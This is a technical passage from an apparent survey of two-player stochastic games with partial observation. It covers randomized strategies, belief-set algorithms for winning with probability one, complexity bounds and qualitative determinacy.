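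The first construction also works only if players notice each round. Cristau and colleagues describe a driver who has to stay on the road at one exit and leave at the next, but notices nothing in between. A pure strategy always fails because it makes the same choice at both exits, and a mixed strategy fails too because it only picks a pure strategy at random. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds with probability 1/4. This problem cannot arise in the games in this report because players receive a signal every round.

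### Players who cannot see their own actions

A strategy for player 1 may set only the probabilities of the actions and leave the draw to an outside device that does not report the result to player 1. Chatterjee and Doyen call player 1's actions invisible in this case. Player 1 then knows how likely each past action was but not which one occurred.

Cristau and colleagues give an example in which two players name bits over pairs of rounds. Player 1 sees neither the state nor the bits that either player names. In the first round of each pair, both players name a bit. If the bits differ, nothing happens in the second round and a new pair begins. If they match, Player 1 must name the same bit again in the second round. Player 1 reaches the target by repeating the bit and loses the game by naming the other one.

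Player 1 wins almost surely with a mixed strategy. Before play, Player 1 tosses one coin for each pair and plans to name the resulting bit twice. Player 1 then never makes a wrong repeat, and the bits agree with probability 1/2 in each pair, whatever Player 2 does.

With a behavioural strategy, Player 1 cannot guarantee more than 1/2. Suppose Player 1 names 0 with probability $p$ in the first round of a pair. Player 2 can respond by naming 0 with probability $1-p$. Then both name 0 with probability $p(1-p)$, and both name 1 with the same probability. The correct bit to repeat is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, and Player 1 has no information about which it is, so any choice in the second round is right with probability 1/2. Player 1 can guarantee 1/2 by tossing a fair coin in every round.

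Player 2 has no strategy that guarantees a positive probability of winning. Against any fixed strategy of Player 2, Player 1 can name the bit that Player 2 is more likely to name in each pair, and then repeat it. The bits agree with probability at least 1/2 each time, so Player 1 wins almost surely. Player 1's strategy can be pure, but it must depend on Player 2's strategy.

This game is not determined if players may use only behavioural strategies. Player 1 has no strategy that wins almost surely, and Player 2 has no strategy that always prevents Player 1 from doing so. Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert conclude in *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals* (2017) that behavioural strategies are too weak for determinacy when players do not see their own actions. They use general strategies instead, while Gripon and Serre use behavioural strategies with invisible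 actions. The two models are almost the same, but who wins can depend on which one is used. The difference between mixed and behavioural strategies is even larger if play restarts after each correct repeat and Player 1 has to reach the target infinitely often. Player 1 still wins almost surely with the mixed strategy, but Player 2 can reduce the chance of winning with any behavioural strategy to 0.

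The mixed strategy needs infinitely many coin tosses before play, but a general strategy needs only four memory states, which record the bit and whether it is the first or second round of the pair. At the start of each pair, the machine stores a new random bit, which it names in both rounds. Player 1 does not see the action, but the stored bit determines what it was. This requires the machine to randomize its memory update.

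### Where a finite machine can randomize

A finite machine can randomize its initial memory state, its actions and its memory updates. Main and Randour compare all eight combinations of random and deterministic parts, assuming that players see their own actions. They treat two strategies as equivalent if both produce the same probabilities of plays against every opponent. Their comparison shows that Kuhn's theorem fails when strategies are restricted to finite memory.

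| Random parts | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Toss one coin and always play the action it chose | Toss a new coin in every round |
| Actions | Toss a new coin in every round | Follow the two-state strategy for Hide-or-Run |
| Start and actions | Follow the two-state strategy for Hide-or-Run | Choose again between Never and Eventually after every throw |
| Updates | Choose again after every throw, with one round of waiting first | Randomize the very first action |
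| Updates and at least one other part | All of these | No finite-memory strategy is out of reach |

The matching game shows how much a machine loses if only its start is random. Such a machine picks one of finitely many pure strategies. If there are $N$ of them, at least one has probability $1/N$ or more, and Player 2 can match that one forever. With eight strategies, Player 1 therefore wins with probability at most 7/8, and can achieve this by picking one of the eight sequences of three actions at random. A machine with random actions does better with a single memory state, because it can choose randomly again in each round.

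Conversely, a machine with random actions can do anything a machine with a random start can. It delays the initial draw and tracks which pure strategies still fit the actions so far. This can take exponentially more memory, and Main and Randour prove that this increase is sometimes unavoidable.

To see why random updates add something new, suppose Player 1 gets a new snowball after every throw and wants to choose again between Never and Eventually. With deterministic updates, each possible memory state leads to only one new state, so the number of possible states can never grow. For Player 1 to have a chance of never throwing again, at least one possible state must at some point have no chance of throwing. A throw at that point rules this state out. After finitely many such throws, no states are left to rule out, and the machine can no longer choose again between Never and Eventually.

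A machine with random updates does not need both a random start and random actions. One extra memory state can replace a random start, because the machine can make its initial draw during the first update. To replace random actions, the machine chooses its next action while updating its memory. For example, the two-state strategy for Hide-or-Run becomes a three-state machine that starts in "never throw" with probability 1/2, and in "throw now" and "wait now, then draw again" with probability 1/4 each. Replacing random actions multiplies the number of memory states by at most $n(k-1)+1$, where $k$ is the number of actions the player has and $n$ is the number of situations the player can distinguish when choosing one.

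Main and Randour first prove the comparison for games in which players see everything, then extend it to partial observation. Their notion of equivalence ignores the objective, so, as Randour points out, two kinds of machine that differ in general may be equally good for a particular objective. In Hide-or-Run, however, whether a player can win positively depends on whether the machine has a random start as well as random actions.

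### When pure strategies are enough

*Randomness for Free* shows that pure strategies are as powerful as randomized ones in POMDPs, where Player 1 has no opponent, and in turn-based games where both players see everything. In all the other classes the paper considers, Player 1 faces an opponent and the game has concurrent moves or partial observation, so randomized strategies can do more than pure ones.

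The proof for POMDPs draws the random numbers in advance, as in Kuhn's theorem. Each sequence of numbers $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ turns the randomized strategy into a pure one, and the winning probability of the randomized strategy is the average over all these pure strategies. At least one of them does at least as well as the average, so Player 1 can use that one instead. The same argument works for almost-sure and positive winning, and for any objective.

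The averaging argument fails when there is an opponent. The fair coin in the matching game is also an average of pure strategies, and almost all of them win against any given strategy of Player 2. But to play without randomizing, Player 1 has to choose one of them before knowing Player 2's strategy, and each one loses to some strategy of Player 2.

In turn-based games with full observation, Player 1 can get arbitrarily close to the value with a pure strategy, whatever the objective. Chatterjee and colleagues rely on a theorem of Martin for this result. Their paper leaves open whether a pure strategy can always match an optimal randomized one exactly. Randour notes that nearly all the standard objectives have optimal strategies that need neither randomness nor memory.

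Even a player without an opponent may have to randomize if they have several goals. In an example from Randour, a player can go to only one of two places and has to reach each with probability at least 1/2. A pure strategy always reaches the same place, so it fails one of the requirements, while a fair coin toss satisfies both. Main and Randour later showed that in Markov decision processes with several payoffs, mixing a bounded number of pure strategies achieves every possible combination of average payoffs, provided those averages are always finite.

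Randomness can also replace memory. If a player has to visit two places infinitely often, a player using a pure strategy has to remember which one to visit next. A player who tosses a coin each time needs no memory and succeeds with probability 1, though not surely.

Chatterjee and colleagues also ask when the rules of a game need randomness. In the two-night guarding game, a guard at the right exit notices Player 2 with probability 1/2. The rules could instead let each player name a bit and have the guard notice Player 2 exactly when the bits agree. Either player can make the draw fair by choosing their bit with a coin toss, so neither can gain from the change. For a draw with $n$ equally likely outcomes, the players name numbers $i$ and $j$ from 0 to $n-1$, and the outcome is $(i+j) \bmod n$.

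Partial observation makes the conversion harder, because the draws must not reveal the state. Suppose two states look alike to Player 1, and the two possible next states have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4 from one, but 1/3 and 2/3 from the other. Two fair coin tosses are always enough for the first draw, but there is a 1/4 chance that the second draw needs more. A player who noticed the delay would know the state. Using 12 equally likely outcomes for both draws avoids this. In general, the number of outcomes can be exponential in the size of the game's description.

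This conversion fails for POMDPs and for turn-based games with full observation, the same two classes in which pure strategies suffice. Without chance in the rules, games in these classes can only have value 0 or 1, so a game with value 1/2 cannot be converted into one. In the other classes, the players can supply the missing randomness, but only if they are allowed to randomize.

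## How can a strategy that wins with probability one be computed?

Player 2 is hiding in one of two rooms, and Player 1 does not know which. Player 1 can break down the left door (action a), break down the right door (action b) or listen (action c). Breaking down the correct door catches Player 2, but breaking down the wrong one lets Player 2 escape for good. Listening reveals the room with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing.

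Player 1 can win almost surely by listening until they know the room and then breaking down its door. If they instead chose among all three actions with equal probability until they knew the room, they would win with probability 3/5.

Given only the rules of the game, an algorithm has to find a strategy that wins with probability one or determine that none exists. It cannot try every strategy, because a strategy may use any probabilities and respond differently to every history. Gripon and Serre show that trying finitely many strategies is enough if Player 1 can randomize and sees which action each random draw selects.

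### Pairing each state with a belief set

The first step is to build a new game, the knowledge arena, whose states are pairs $(s, K)$, where $s$ is the real state and $K$ is Player 1's belief set, which always contains $s$. In the room game, Player 2 is in the left room in states $q_1$ and $r_1$ and in the right room in $q_2$ and $r_2$. Player 1 knows which room Player 2 is in only in $r_1$ and $r_2$. The pairs are $(q_1, \{q_1, q_2\})$, $(q_2, \{q_1, q_2\})$, $(r_1, \{r_1\})$ and $(r_2, \{r_2\})$, plus one each for "caught" and "escaped".

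The state $s$ changes as in the original game, and $K$ follows the usual update rule for belief sets. Player 1 sees $K$ but not $s$. Player 2 sees the same as before, so they may not know $K$.

Player 1 can already compute $K$ from their own actions and signals, so seeing it gives them no new information. They can also recover the latest signal from $K$, since all the states in $K$ look alike to them. Each strategy in one game therefore corresponds to exactly one strategy in the other, and the two win with the same probability against every strategy of Player 2. A strategy that depends only on $K$ is memoryless in the new game, and a finite machine can carry it out in the original game by keeping track of $K$.

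A simpler construction would drop $s$ and use only the belief sets as states. This works for sure winning, as *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) shows, but it fails for almost-sure winning. *Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular* (Doyen, 2024) explains why, using a version of the bit game without signals. If the state is only the set {0, 1}, Player 2 can choose the bit after hearing the guess, so Player 1 never wins, even by guessing with a coin toss. Keeping $s$ makes Player 2 choose the bit before the guess.

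Player 1 may also reach the target without noticing. One way to handle this is to make the play stay in a target state once it gets there. Bertrand and colleagues instead drop target states from the belief set before each update. Player 1 then acts as if they have not won yet, which does no harm if they have.

### Playing every allowed action

A belief set is *good* if a single strategy of Player 1 wins almost surely from every state in it. The strategy must be the same for all these states because Player 1 cannot tell them apart. An action is *allowed* in a good belief set $K$ if it leads only to good belief sets, whichever state in $K$ is the real one and whatever Player 2 does.

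The set $\{q_1, q_2\}$ is good. Actions a and b are not allowed there, because a wins from $q_1$ but lets Player 2 escape from $q_2$, while b wins from $q_2$ but lets Player 2 escape from $q_1$. Action c is allowed, because it leads only to $\{q_1, q_2\}$, $\{r_1\}$ or $\{r_2\}$, which are all good. Once Player 1 knows that Player 2 is in the left room, a and c are allowed but b is not.

An almost-surely winning strategy can use only allowed actions. Otherwise, it would play with positive probability an action that can lead to a bad belief set $K'$. Whatever Player 1 did next, Player 2 could make the strategy fail with positive probability from at least one state in $K'$. Every state in $K'$ can occur after the same signals, so the original strategy would also fail with positive probability from some state in $K$. Therefore, every good belief set has at least one allowed action.

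Gripon and Serre prove that Player 1 wins almost surely from any good belief set by choosing among the allowed actions with equal probability. The proof has three steps:

1. Once Player 1 uses this uniform strategy, Player 2 has a POMDP with a safety objective. If Player 2 can win it with positive probability, they can do so with finite memory. They play at random for a while, bet that the play has reached a particular state from which they can stay safe forever, and then act as if the bet were right. The uniform strategy therefore has to be tested only against finite-memory strategies.

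2. Fix one of these strategies, and let $m$ be the state of Player 2's memory. There are finitely many situations $(s, K, m)$. Give the number 0 to those in which Player 1 has reached the target. Then repeatedly give the next number to every situation from which some allowed action has a positive chance of leading to a situation that already has a number. If a situation with a good belief set never gets a number, allowed actions can lead only to other situations without one. A strategy that uses only allowed actions would then never reach the target. But some strategy wins almost surely from there, and it uses only allowed actions, so every situation with a good belief set must have a number.

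3. Uniform play has a positive chance of moving to a lower number in every round. If there are $N$ situations, Player 1 therefore reaches the target within $N$ rounds with at least some fixed probability $p > 0$. If this fails, the belief set is still good, so Player 1 gets another attempt. The probability of failing $k$ times in a row is at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to 0.

The third step works only if Player 2's memory is finite. With infinitely many situations, Player 1's chance of success could shrink from one attempt to the next, as it does in Hide-or-Run when Player 2 waits longer to run.

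The uniform strategy is not always the fastest. In the room game, Player 1 needs two rounds on average to learn the room. Player 1 could then catch Player 2 in one round by breaking down the door, but instead keeps tossing a coin between doing that and listening again, which takes two rounds on average.

The proof also relies on Player 1 seeing their own actions. Gripon and Serre originally claimed the result without this assumption, but Chatterjee and Doyen found that belief sets are not enough in that case.

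### Searching for the right actions

A uniform strategy of this kind is just a choice of a non-empty set of actions for each belief set, so an algorithm can try them all. In the room game, there are three belief sets in which Player 1's action matters and seven possible choices for each, which makes 343 strategies. Only four of them win almost surely:

| Belief set | Winning choices |
|---|---|
| $\{q_1, q_2\}$ | {c} |
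| $\{r_1\}$ | {a} or {a, c} |
| $\{r_2\}$ | {b} or {b, c} |

The largest choice in each row is the set of allowed actions.

A game with $n$ states and $m$ actions for Player 1 has up to $(2^m - 1)^{2^n - 1}$ strategies to try. For a blind player with two actions in a game with five states, this is $3^{31}$, or about $6 \cdot 10^{14}$. To test each strategy, the algorithm solves Player 2's POMDP, which takes time exponential in the number of pairs $(s, K)$. That number can be exponential in $n$. The number of strategies and the time per test are therefore both at most doubly exponential, and so is their product, which puts the problem in 2EXPTIME.

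Gripon and Serre call their own search naive. If Player 2 sees everything, it is faster to eliminate bad belief sets, as Chatterjee and colleagues do. They study games in which Player 2 chooses the next state after seeing Player 1's action. With simultaneous moves and chance, the method works as follows:

1. Assume that every belief set is good.
2. In each remaining belief set, keep only the actions that are certain to lead to remaining belief sets.
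3. Give the number 0 to the pairs $(s, K)$ in which $s$ is a target state. Repeatedly give the next number to every pair from which, whatever Player 2 does, at least one of the kept actions has a positive chance of leading to a pair that already has a number.
4. Remove every belief set that contains a state whose pair has no number, and return to step 2. Stop when there is nothing to remove.

In the first pass through the room game, only the pair for "escaped" gets no number, so the algorithm removes {escaped}. In the second pass, it drops a and b from $\{q_1, q_2\}$, because each could let Player 2 escape. It also drops b from $\{r_1\}$ and a from $\{r_2\}$. The pairs for $r_1$ and $r_2$ now get the number 1, and those for $q_1$ and $q_2$ get 2 because listening may reveal the room. Every remaining pair has a number, so the algorithm stops.

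If listening never revealed anything, the second pass would not number $q_1$ or $q_2$, and the algorithm would remove $\{q_1, q_2\}$ as well. In a longer game, it would then have to drop every earlier action that could lead to $\{q_1, q_2\}$, which could make other belief sets bad.

There are at most $2^n - 1$ belief sets, and each pass except the last removes at least one. A pass takes time polynomial in the number of pairs, so the total time is exponential and the one-sided problem is in EXPTIME. An implementation can save space by storing only the maximal good belief sets, because every non-empty subset of a good belief set is also good.

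### Why a less informed opponent costs more

The elimination method lets Player 2 choose the best action for each pair $(s, K)$ separately, which is realistic only if Player 2 knows both the state and Player 1's belief set. In the earlier game, Player 2 has to name a secret bit to keep the play from the target. If a fair coin sets a new bit each round and Player 2 cannot see it, Player 1 wins almost surely, but the elimination method would miss this win.

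An algorithm for the two-sided game has to track which states Player 2 considers possible and what Player 1 may believe in each. Player 2's belief set is therefore a set of pairs $(s, K)$, where $s$ is a state and $K$ is a belief set of Player 1 that contains $s$. The second exponential comes from the number of possible sets of pairs. With 10 states, there can be $10 \cdot 2^9 = 5{,}120$ pairs and up to $2^{5120}$ sets of them.

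Bertrand and colleagues also use elimination in the two-sided case. They first mark a belief set as bad if it contains a state from which Player 2 can surely stay safe. Player 1 has to avoid these sets, but avoiding them may cut off every route to the target. The algorithm therefore solves a new game in which Player 1 also loses by entering a bad belief set. If Player 2 can win this game with positive probability from other belief sets, the algorithm marks those as bad too and repeats. There are at most $2^n$ rounds, but each one can take doubly exponential time because Player 2 has to reason about Player 1's beliefs.

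Gripon and Serre's search takes exponential rather than doubly exponential time if Player 1 always sees the state, even if Player 2 does not. Each belief set then contains a single state, so there are only $n$ pairs. The search therefore tries at most $(2^m - 1)^n$ strategies, and testing each one takes exponential time.

### Why no algorithm can do much better

In the worst case, every algorithm needs exponential time for the one-sided game and doubly exponential time for the two-sided game. The proofs translate computations of alternating Turing machines into games. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. In an alternating Turing machine, two players take turns choosing the next step, and the machine accepts its input if the first player can force it into an accepting state. Deciding whether it accepts is EXPTIME-hard if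 the tape has polynomial length and 2EXPTIME-hard if the tape has exponential length.

For the one-sided game, Chatterjee and colleagues extend Reif's proof for sure winning. Player 1 makes the first player's choices, Player 2 makes the second player's, and Player 1 wins if the machine accepts. Player 1 must also announce the symbol in the cell the machine is reading. To check these announcements directly, the game would have to store the whole tape. A tape with 100 cells and three symbols has $3^{100}$ possible contents, or about $5 \cdot 10^{47}$, which is far too many for a game that must have polynomial size.

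Player 2 secretly chooses one cell before play begins. The hidden part of the state records only the number of this cell and its current symbol, which gives 300 combinations. Player 1 loses if they announce the wrong symbol for this cell. Because Player 1 does not know which cell Player 2 chose, even an occasional wrong symbol gives a positive probability of losing. To win almost surely, Player 1 has to simulate the machine correctly, and this succeeds exactly when the machine accepts.

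Gripon and Serre adapt this idea to a tape of exponential length. The players still choose the machine's steps, but Player 2 also describes the tape, cell by cell, after each step. Player 1 can secretly mark a cell and later check whether Player 2 updated it correctly. If not, Player 1 wins. The mark has to be secret because Player 2 would otherwise describe the marked cell correctly and lie about another one.

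Player 1 could also cheat, by marking one cell and later comparing it with a different one. To catch this, Player 2 secretly chooses one position in the address, and the game stores only that position and the marked cell's bit there. For a 20-bit address, there are 40 combinations of position and bit value. Storing the full address would require distinguishing about a million cells, and in general this number is exponential in the number of bits. When Player 1 accuses Player 2 of cheating, the game compares the stored bit with the bit at the same position in the second cell's address, and Player 1 loses if they differ.

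Player 1 may restart the computation at any time. If the machine accepts, Player 2 can avoid losing only by cheating in every run. Player 1 has a positive chance of marking the right cell in each run, so Player 1 eventually catches Player 2 with probability 1. If the machine does not accept, Player 1 can win only by making a false accusation, which carries a positive risk of losing.

The two-sided problem is therefore 2EXPTIME-complete, while the one-sided problem is EXPTIME-complete. 2EXPTIME strictly contains EXPTIME, so the two-sided problem is provably harder.

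### Reaching the target infinitely often

Almost-sure Büchi objectives can be reduced to almost-sure reachability, a reduction Doyen credits to Baier, Größer and Bertrand. The reduction adds a new state called "done". Whenever the play visits a Büchi target, it moves to "done" with probability 1/2 and stays there; otherwise it continues as before. In the new game, Player 1 has to reach "done".

To see why this works, fix a strategy for each player and let $V$ be the number of visits to Büchi targets in the original game. After $k$ visits, the new game is still going with probability $2^{-k}$, so

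$$\Pr(\text{never reaching done}) = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} 2^{-k} \Pr(V = k).$$

The sum includes only finite values of $k$, because a play with infinitely many visits avoids "done" with probability 0. The sum equals 0 exactly when $V$ is infinite with probability 1. A strategy therefore reaches "done" almost surely in the new game exactly when it satisfies the Büchi objective almost surely in the original.

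The coin does not change what the players know while the game continues, so belief sets and uniform play are still enough. The complexity is also still EXPTIME for one-sided games and 2EXPTIME for two-sided ones. It cannot be lower, because reachability is the special case of a Büchi objective in which the play stays in the target forever once it gets there.

The reduction works only for winning with probability 1. If a play visits a Büchi target once and never again, it reaches "done" with probability 1/2 even though it fails the Büchi objective. A strategy can therefore win with positive probability in the new game without doing so in the original.

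### More general kinds of information

So far, Player 1 has received one of finitely many signals in each round. This model cannot describe a scout who watches a building for weeks and then reports everything at once, because the number of possible reports grows with the length of the watch. Doyen studies a more general model that specifies directly which histories Player 1 cannot tell apart. Such histories must have the same length and the same actions of Player 1, and they must have been indistinguishable to Player 1 at every earlier point.

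To solve such a game, Doyen's algorithm needs a way to sort the infinitely many histories into finitely many abstract states. This sorting has to meet three conditions for any two histories in the same abstract state:

- They agree on whether the play has reached the target.
- If the same move extends both, they again share an abstract state.
- The histories that Player 1 confuses with the first fall into the same abstract states as those that Player 1 confuses with the second.

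Doyen calls a game regular if such a sorting exists. Ordinary games with signals are regular, with the pairs $(s, K)$ as abstract states.

For regular games in which the opponent sees everything, elimination still decides whether Player 1 can win almost surely with a reachability or Büchi objective. It keeps an action only if it is safe in every abstract state that Player 1 cannot rule out. For a fixed number of actions, the running time is quadratic in the number of abstract states. Player 1 needs at most enough memory to track the current abstract state.

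However, strategies in the original game and the abstract game no longer correspond. Doyen constructs a small game with six outcomes in which Player 1 can tell two situations apart in the original but not in the abstract version. Player 1 can therefore play a different action in each situation in the original, but must use the same probabilities in both in the abstract game. Player 2 can then produce outcome probabilities that are impossible against Player 1's original strategy. The elimination method still gives the right answer for almost-sure reachability and Büchi objectives, but a solution of the abstract game need not carry over for other objectives. Earlier work by Berwanger, Doyen and Soullard shows that solutions always carry over for pure strategies and sure winning.

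The number of abstract states can also be very large. Doyen applies the method to games with $k$ observers who share everything they know whenever they communicate, while only one player takes actions that control the system. Deciding almost-sure reachability in these games is complete for $(k+1)$-EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by a tower of $k+1$ exponentials.

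## If Player 1 cannot win with probability one, what can the opponent guarantee?

In the one-night guarding game, what the players can guarantee depends on where the exits lead.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| An unguarded exit leads back to the start, and both players try again | Player 1 wins almost surely |
| An unguarded exit leads to safety | Both players win positively |
| A third exit leads to safety, and Player 1 can never guard it | Player 2 wins surely |

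In the first version, a guard who tosses a coin every night has a new chance of 1/2 each time. The second version is the original game, which has value 1/2. In the third, Player 2 takes the third exit.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that every reachability game falls into exactly one of these three cases, even when both players have partial observation. This property is called qualitative determinacy to distinguish it from ordinary determinacy, which means that the game has a value.

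If Player 1 has no almost-surely winning strategy, then each of Player 1's strategies fails to win with probability one against some strategy of Player 2, but Player 2's choice might depend on Player 1's strategy. The theorem guarantees more, namely that a single strategy of Player 2 has a positive chance of winning against all of Player 1's strategies. This guarantee does not hold in the matching game if both players must use pure strategies, or in the game of repeated bits if players cannot see their own actions and use only behavioural strategies. The theorem therefore requires that players can see their own actions or may use general strategies.

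The middle case covers games with very different values. If there are 100 exits to safety and Player 1 can guard only one, the value is 1/100. In Hide-or-Run, with Player 1 as the runner, the value is 1, but the player with the snowball still wins with positive probability.

The theorem combines two claims:

- Either Player 1 wins positively or Player 2 wins surely.
- Either Player 1 wins almost surely or Player 2 wins positively.

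If Player 1 does not win almost surely and Player 2 does not win surely, both must win positively.

### Can Player 2 surely stay safe?

Suppose Player 1 secretly puts an alarm on the left or right exit of a building while Player 2 enters it. Player 2 can enter through the front door or the back door, and a panel at the back door shows which exit has the alarm. The next night, Player 2 has to leave by one of the two exits. If that exit has the alarm, Player 1 catches Player 2. Otherwise, Player 2 is safe for good.

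Player 2 wins surely by using the back door. If they use the front door, their belief set becomes {left alarm, right alarm}, so neither exit is certain to be safe.

An algorithm can find this out by working with Player 2's belief sets. It starts with the collection of all non-empty sets of non-target states and repeatedly removes those from which Player 2 cannot be sure of staying inside the collection. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the current collection, the next one is

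$$\Phi(\mathcal{L}) = \{\, L \in \mathcal{L} \mid \text{for some action } j,\ \mathcal{B}_2(L,d) \in \mathcal{L} \text{ for every signal } d \text{ that can follow } j \,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_2(L,d)$ is Player 2's next belief set after signal $d$. Player 2 chooses an action, but has to be ready for every signal the action might produce.

| Belief set | With the back door | Without the back door |
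|---|---|---|
| {left alarm}, {right alarm}, {safe} | Stay | Stay |
| {left alarm, right alarm} | Goes in pass 1 | Goes in pass 1 |
| {start} | Stays | Goes in pass 2 |

There are only finitely many belief sets, so the removals must stop. The final collection $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is the greatest fixed point of $\Phi$, the largest collection that $\Phi$ leaves unchanged.

Player 2 wins surely from every belief set in $\mathcal{L}_\infty$. Each of these sets has an action that keeps the next belief set in $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ whatever signal arrives, and Player 2 always plays such an action. The real state always belongs to the belief set, and no set in $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ contains a target state, so the play never reaches the target. This strategy is pure and needs only enough memory to track the belief set.

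From every other belief set, Player 1 wins with positive probability by choosing uniformly at random among all actions. To prove this, suppose that the algorithm removes $L$ in pass $r$ and that every state in $L$ has positive probability at the start. We show by induction on $r$ that Player 1 reaches the target within $r$ rounds with positive probability, whatever Player 2 does.

Let $j$ be any action that Player 2 might play first. Because the algorithm removed $L$ in pass $r$, some signal $d$ can follow $j$ and produce a belief set $L'$ that was no longer in the collection. There are two possibilities:

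- $L'$ contains a target state. Player 1 plays every action with positive probability, so every state in $L'$ really can occur together with $d$. Player 1 therefore has a positive chance of reaching the target in this round.
- The algorithm removed $L'$ in an earlier pass. After $d$, every state in $L'$ again has positive probability. By induction, Player 1 has a positive chance of reaching the target within another $r-1$ rounds.

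Only the first possibility can arise in pass 1, which is the base case of the induction. This completes the proof that either Player 1 wins positively or Player 2 wins surely.

As Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023), in *Games on Graphs*, point out, the proof also bounds how long Player 1 needs and how likely success is. Suppose the game has $n$ states and a known starting state, Player 1 has $m$ actions, and $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability. Against any pure strategy of Player 2, at least one play reaches the target within $2^n$ rounds, and each round contributes a factor of at least $p/m$. Player 1 therefore succeeds within $2^n$ rounds with probability at least

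$$\left(\frac{p}{m}\right)^{2^n}.$$

Player 2 cannot do better by randomizing, because a randomized strategy is an average of pure ones. The bound is positive but can be tiny. With five states, two actions and $p = 1/2$, it is $2^{-64}$, or about $5 \cdot 10^{-20}$.

### Can Player 1 win almost surely?

To win almost surely, Player 1 must avoid their bad belief sets, those from which Player 2 can win with positive probability. The algorithm finds these sets by solving a series of auxiliary games in which Player 1 also loses by entering a belief set it has already marked as bad.

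For example, suppose unguarded exits lead to safety, but Player 1 can also lock both exits for the night, which keeps Player 2 inside. The set {safe} is bad. In the next auxiliary game, Player 1 cannot risk guarding either exit, because Player 2 might escape through the other one. Player 1 can therefore only lock the exits, which never catches Player 2, so {start} is bad too.

Player 2 wins positively from the start by tossing a coin every night to choose an exit. If Player 1 ever guards an exit, Player 2 has a 1/2 chance of escaping that night. If Player 1 locks both exits every night, Player 2 stays inside forever, which also counts as a win.

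In general, call an action allowed if it cannot lead Player 1 to a belief set already on the bad list. Each auxiliary game gives two ways to find another bad set $K$:

- $K$ has no allowed action.
- $K$ contains a state $s$ from which Player 2 can surely avoid the target as long as Player 1 uses only allowed actions. The operator $\Phi$ can check this, applied to the game whose states are pairs $(s, K)$.

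We must show that Player 2 can win positively from these sets in the original game, where Player 1 may use any action. Player 2 first tosses a coin. On heads, Player 2 guesses that the state is $s$ and that Player 1 will use only allowed actions, and plays the strategy that is sure to avoid the target if this guess is right. On tails, Player 2 plays at random for a random number of rounds, guesses that Player 1 has just entered a particular bad set $B$, and switches to a strategy that wins positively from $B$.

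If Player 1 uses only allowed actions no matter what Player 2 does, then Player 2 wins when the coin shows heads and the state is $s$. If not, some sequence of Player 2's actions gives Player 1 a positive probability of playing a forbidden action and entering a bad set $B$. By playing at random, Player 2 has a positive probability of producing that sequence, switching at the right moment and betting on the right set. Most of these bets will be wrong, and Player 2 may never find out which were right, but Player 2 needs only a positive probability of winning. If $K$ has no allowed action, the bet on tails alone is enough.

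Once the algorithm finds no more bad sets, Player 1 wins almost surely from every remaining set. Each of these sets has an allowed action, and Player 2 cannot surely avoid the target from any state in it. By the result for positive winning, Player 1 can choose uniformly among the allowed actions and reach the target within $N$ rounds with probability at least $q$, for some fixed $N$ and $q > 0$. If this attempt fails, Player 1's belief set is still not bad, so Player 1 can keep trying and succeed with probability 1.

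This is the same strategy as in the previous section, but the new proof does not assume that Player 2 has finite memory. The same $q$ works against every strategy of Player 2, so Player 2 cannot reduce Player 1's chances from one attempt to the next.

### Why Player 2 must track Player 1's beliefs

Player 1's allowed actions depend on its belief set, so to predict what a careful Player 1 might do, Player 2 has to consider which belief sets Player 1 may have. If an action is forbidden in all of them, Player 2 can rule it out, along with any states that only this action could have produced. Player 2's own signals alone may not rule out these states.

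Player 2 therefore keeps a set of pairs $(s, K)$, as in the previous section, and the number of such sets is doubly exponential. Gimbert (2009), in *Two-player Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, shows that Player 2 sometimes needs this much memory, using a guessing game with an even number $n$ of objects:

1. The game randomly chooses a set $E$ of $n/2$ objects and shows it only to Player 1.
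2. Player 1 announces half of all the sets of this size, none of which may be $E$.
3. Player 2 gets one guess at $E$ for each set that Player 1 announced.
4. The game starts again with a new set.

Player 2 gets a positive chance of winning the whole game if Player 1 cheats, and Player 1 gets one if Player 2 fails to guess $E$.

With four objects, there are six sets of two. Player 1 announces three of them, and Player 2 can guess the other three, one of which must be $E$. This requires remembering which of the $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ possible collections Player 1 announced. With six objects there are 184,756 collections, and with ten there are about $4 \cdot 10^{74}$. If Player 2 has too little memory to distinguish all the collections, Player 1 can repeatedly make Player 2 risk missing $E$, and so wins almost surely.

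The game needs far fewer states because it stores only one randomly chosen object from $E$, not all of $E$. As far as Player 1 knows, this object could be any member of $E$, so Player 2 is in effect guessing Player 1's belief set.

The stored object also deters cheating. For each announced set, Player 1 must secretly mark an object that is not in $E$. If Player 1 announces $E$ itself, any object they mark might be the stored one, in which case they lose. Player 1 must also count the announcements in binary, and the game detects a mistake with positive probability.

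Player 2 needs only exponential memory if Player 1 sees the state, because Player 1's belief set then contains only that state. The same is true if Player 2 sees Player 1's signals and can compute Player 1's belief set directly.

### What each question costs

Better information can also reduce the time needed to decide who wins. The table combines results from *Games on Graphs* with de Alfaro and Henzinger's polynomial-time result, cited by Gimbert, for games in which both players see everything.

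| Who is better informed | Does Player 1 win positively, or Player 2 surely? | Does Player 1 win almost surely, or Player 2 positively? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Player 1 sees the state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Player 2 sees Player 1's signals, but not always the state | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Player 2 sees everything | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
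| Both see everything | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |

In the middle column, only Player 2's information matters, because Player 1 can play at random without looking at any signals. If Player 2 sees the state, each of their belief sets contains a single state. Applying $\Phi$ then requires checking at most $n$ sets instead of $2^n - 1$.

The time in the right-hand column falls for the same reasons as the memory. If Player 1 sees the state, Player 2 has at most $2^n$ sets of pairs to consider. If Player 2 sees Player 1's signals, they need only track $K$ and their own set of possible states, which gives at most $2^n \cdot 2^n = 4^n$ combinations.

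### Büchi objectives

*Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals* extends the second claim to Büchi objectives. Either Player 1 can almost surely visit the target infinitely often, or Player 2 has a strategy that, with positive probability, limits the visits to finitely many.

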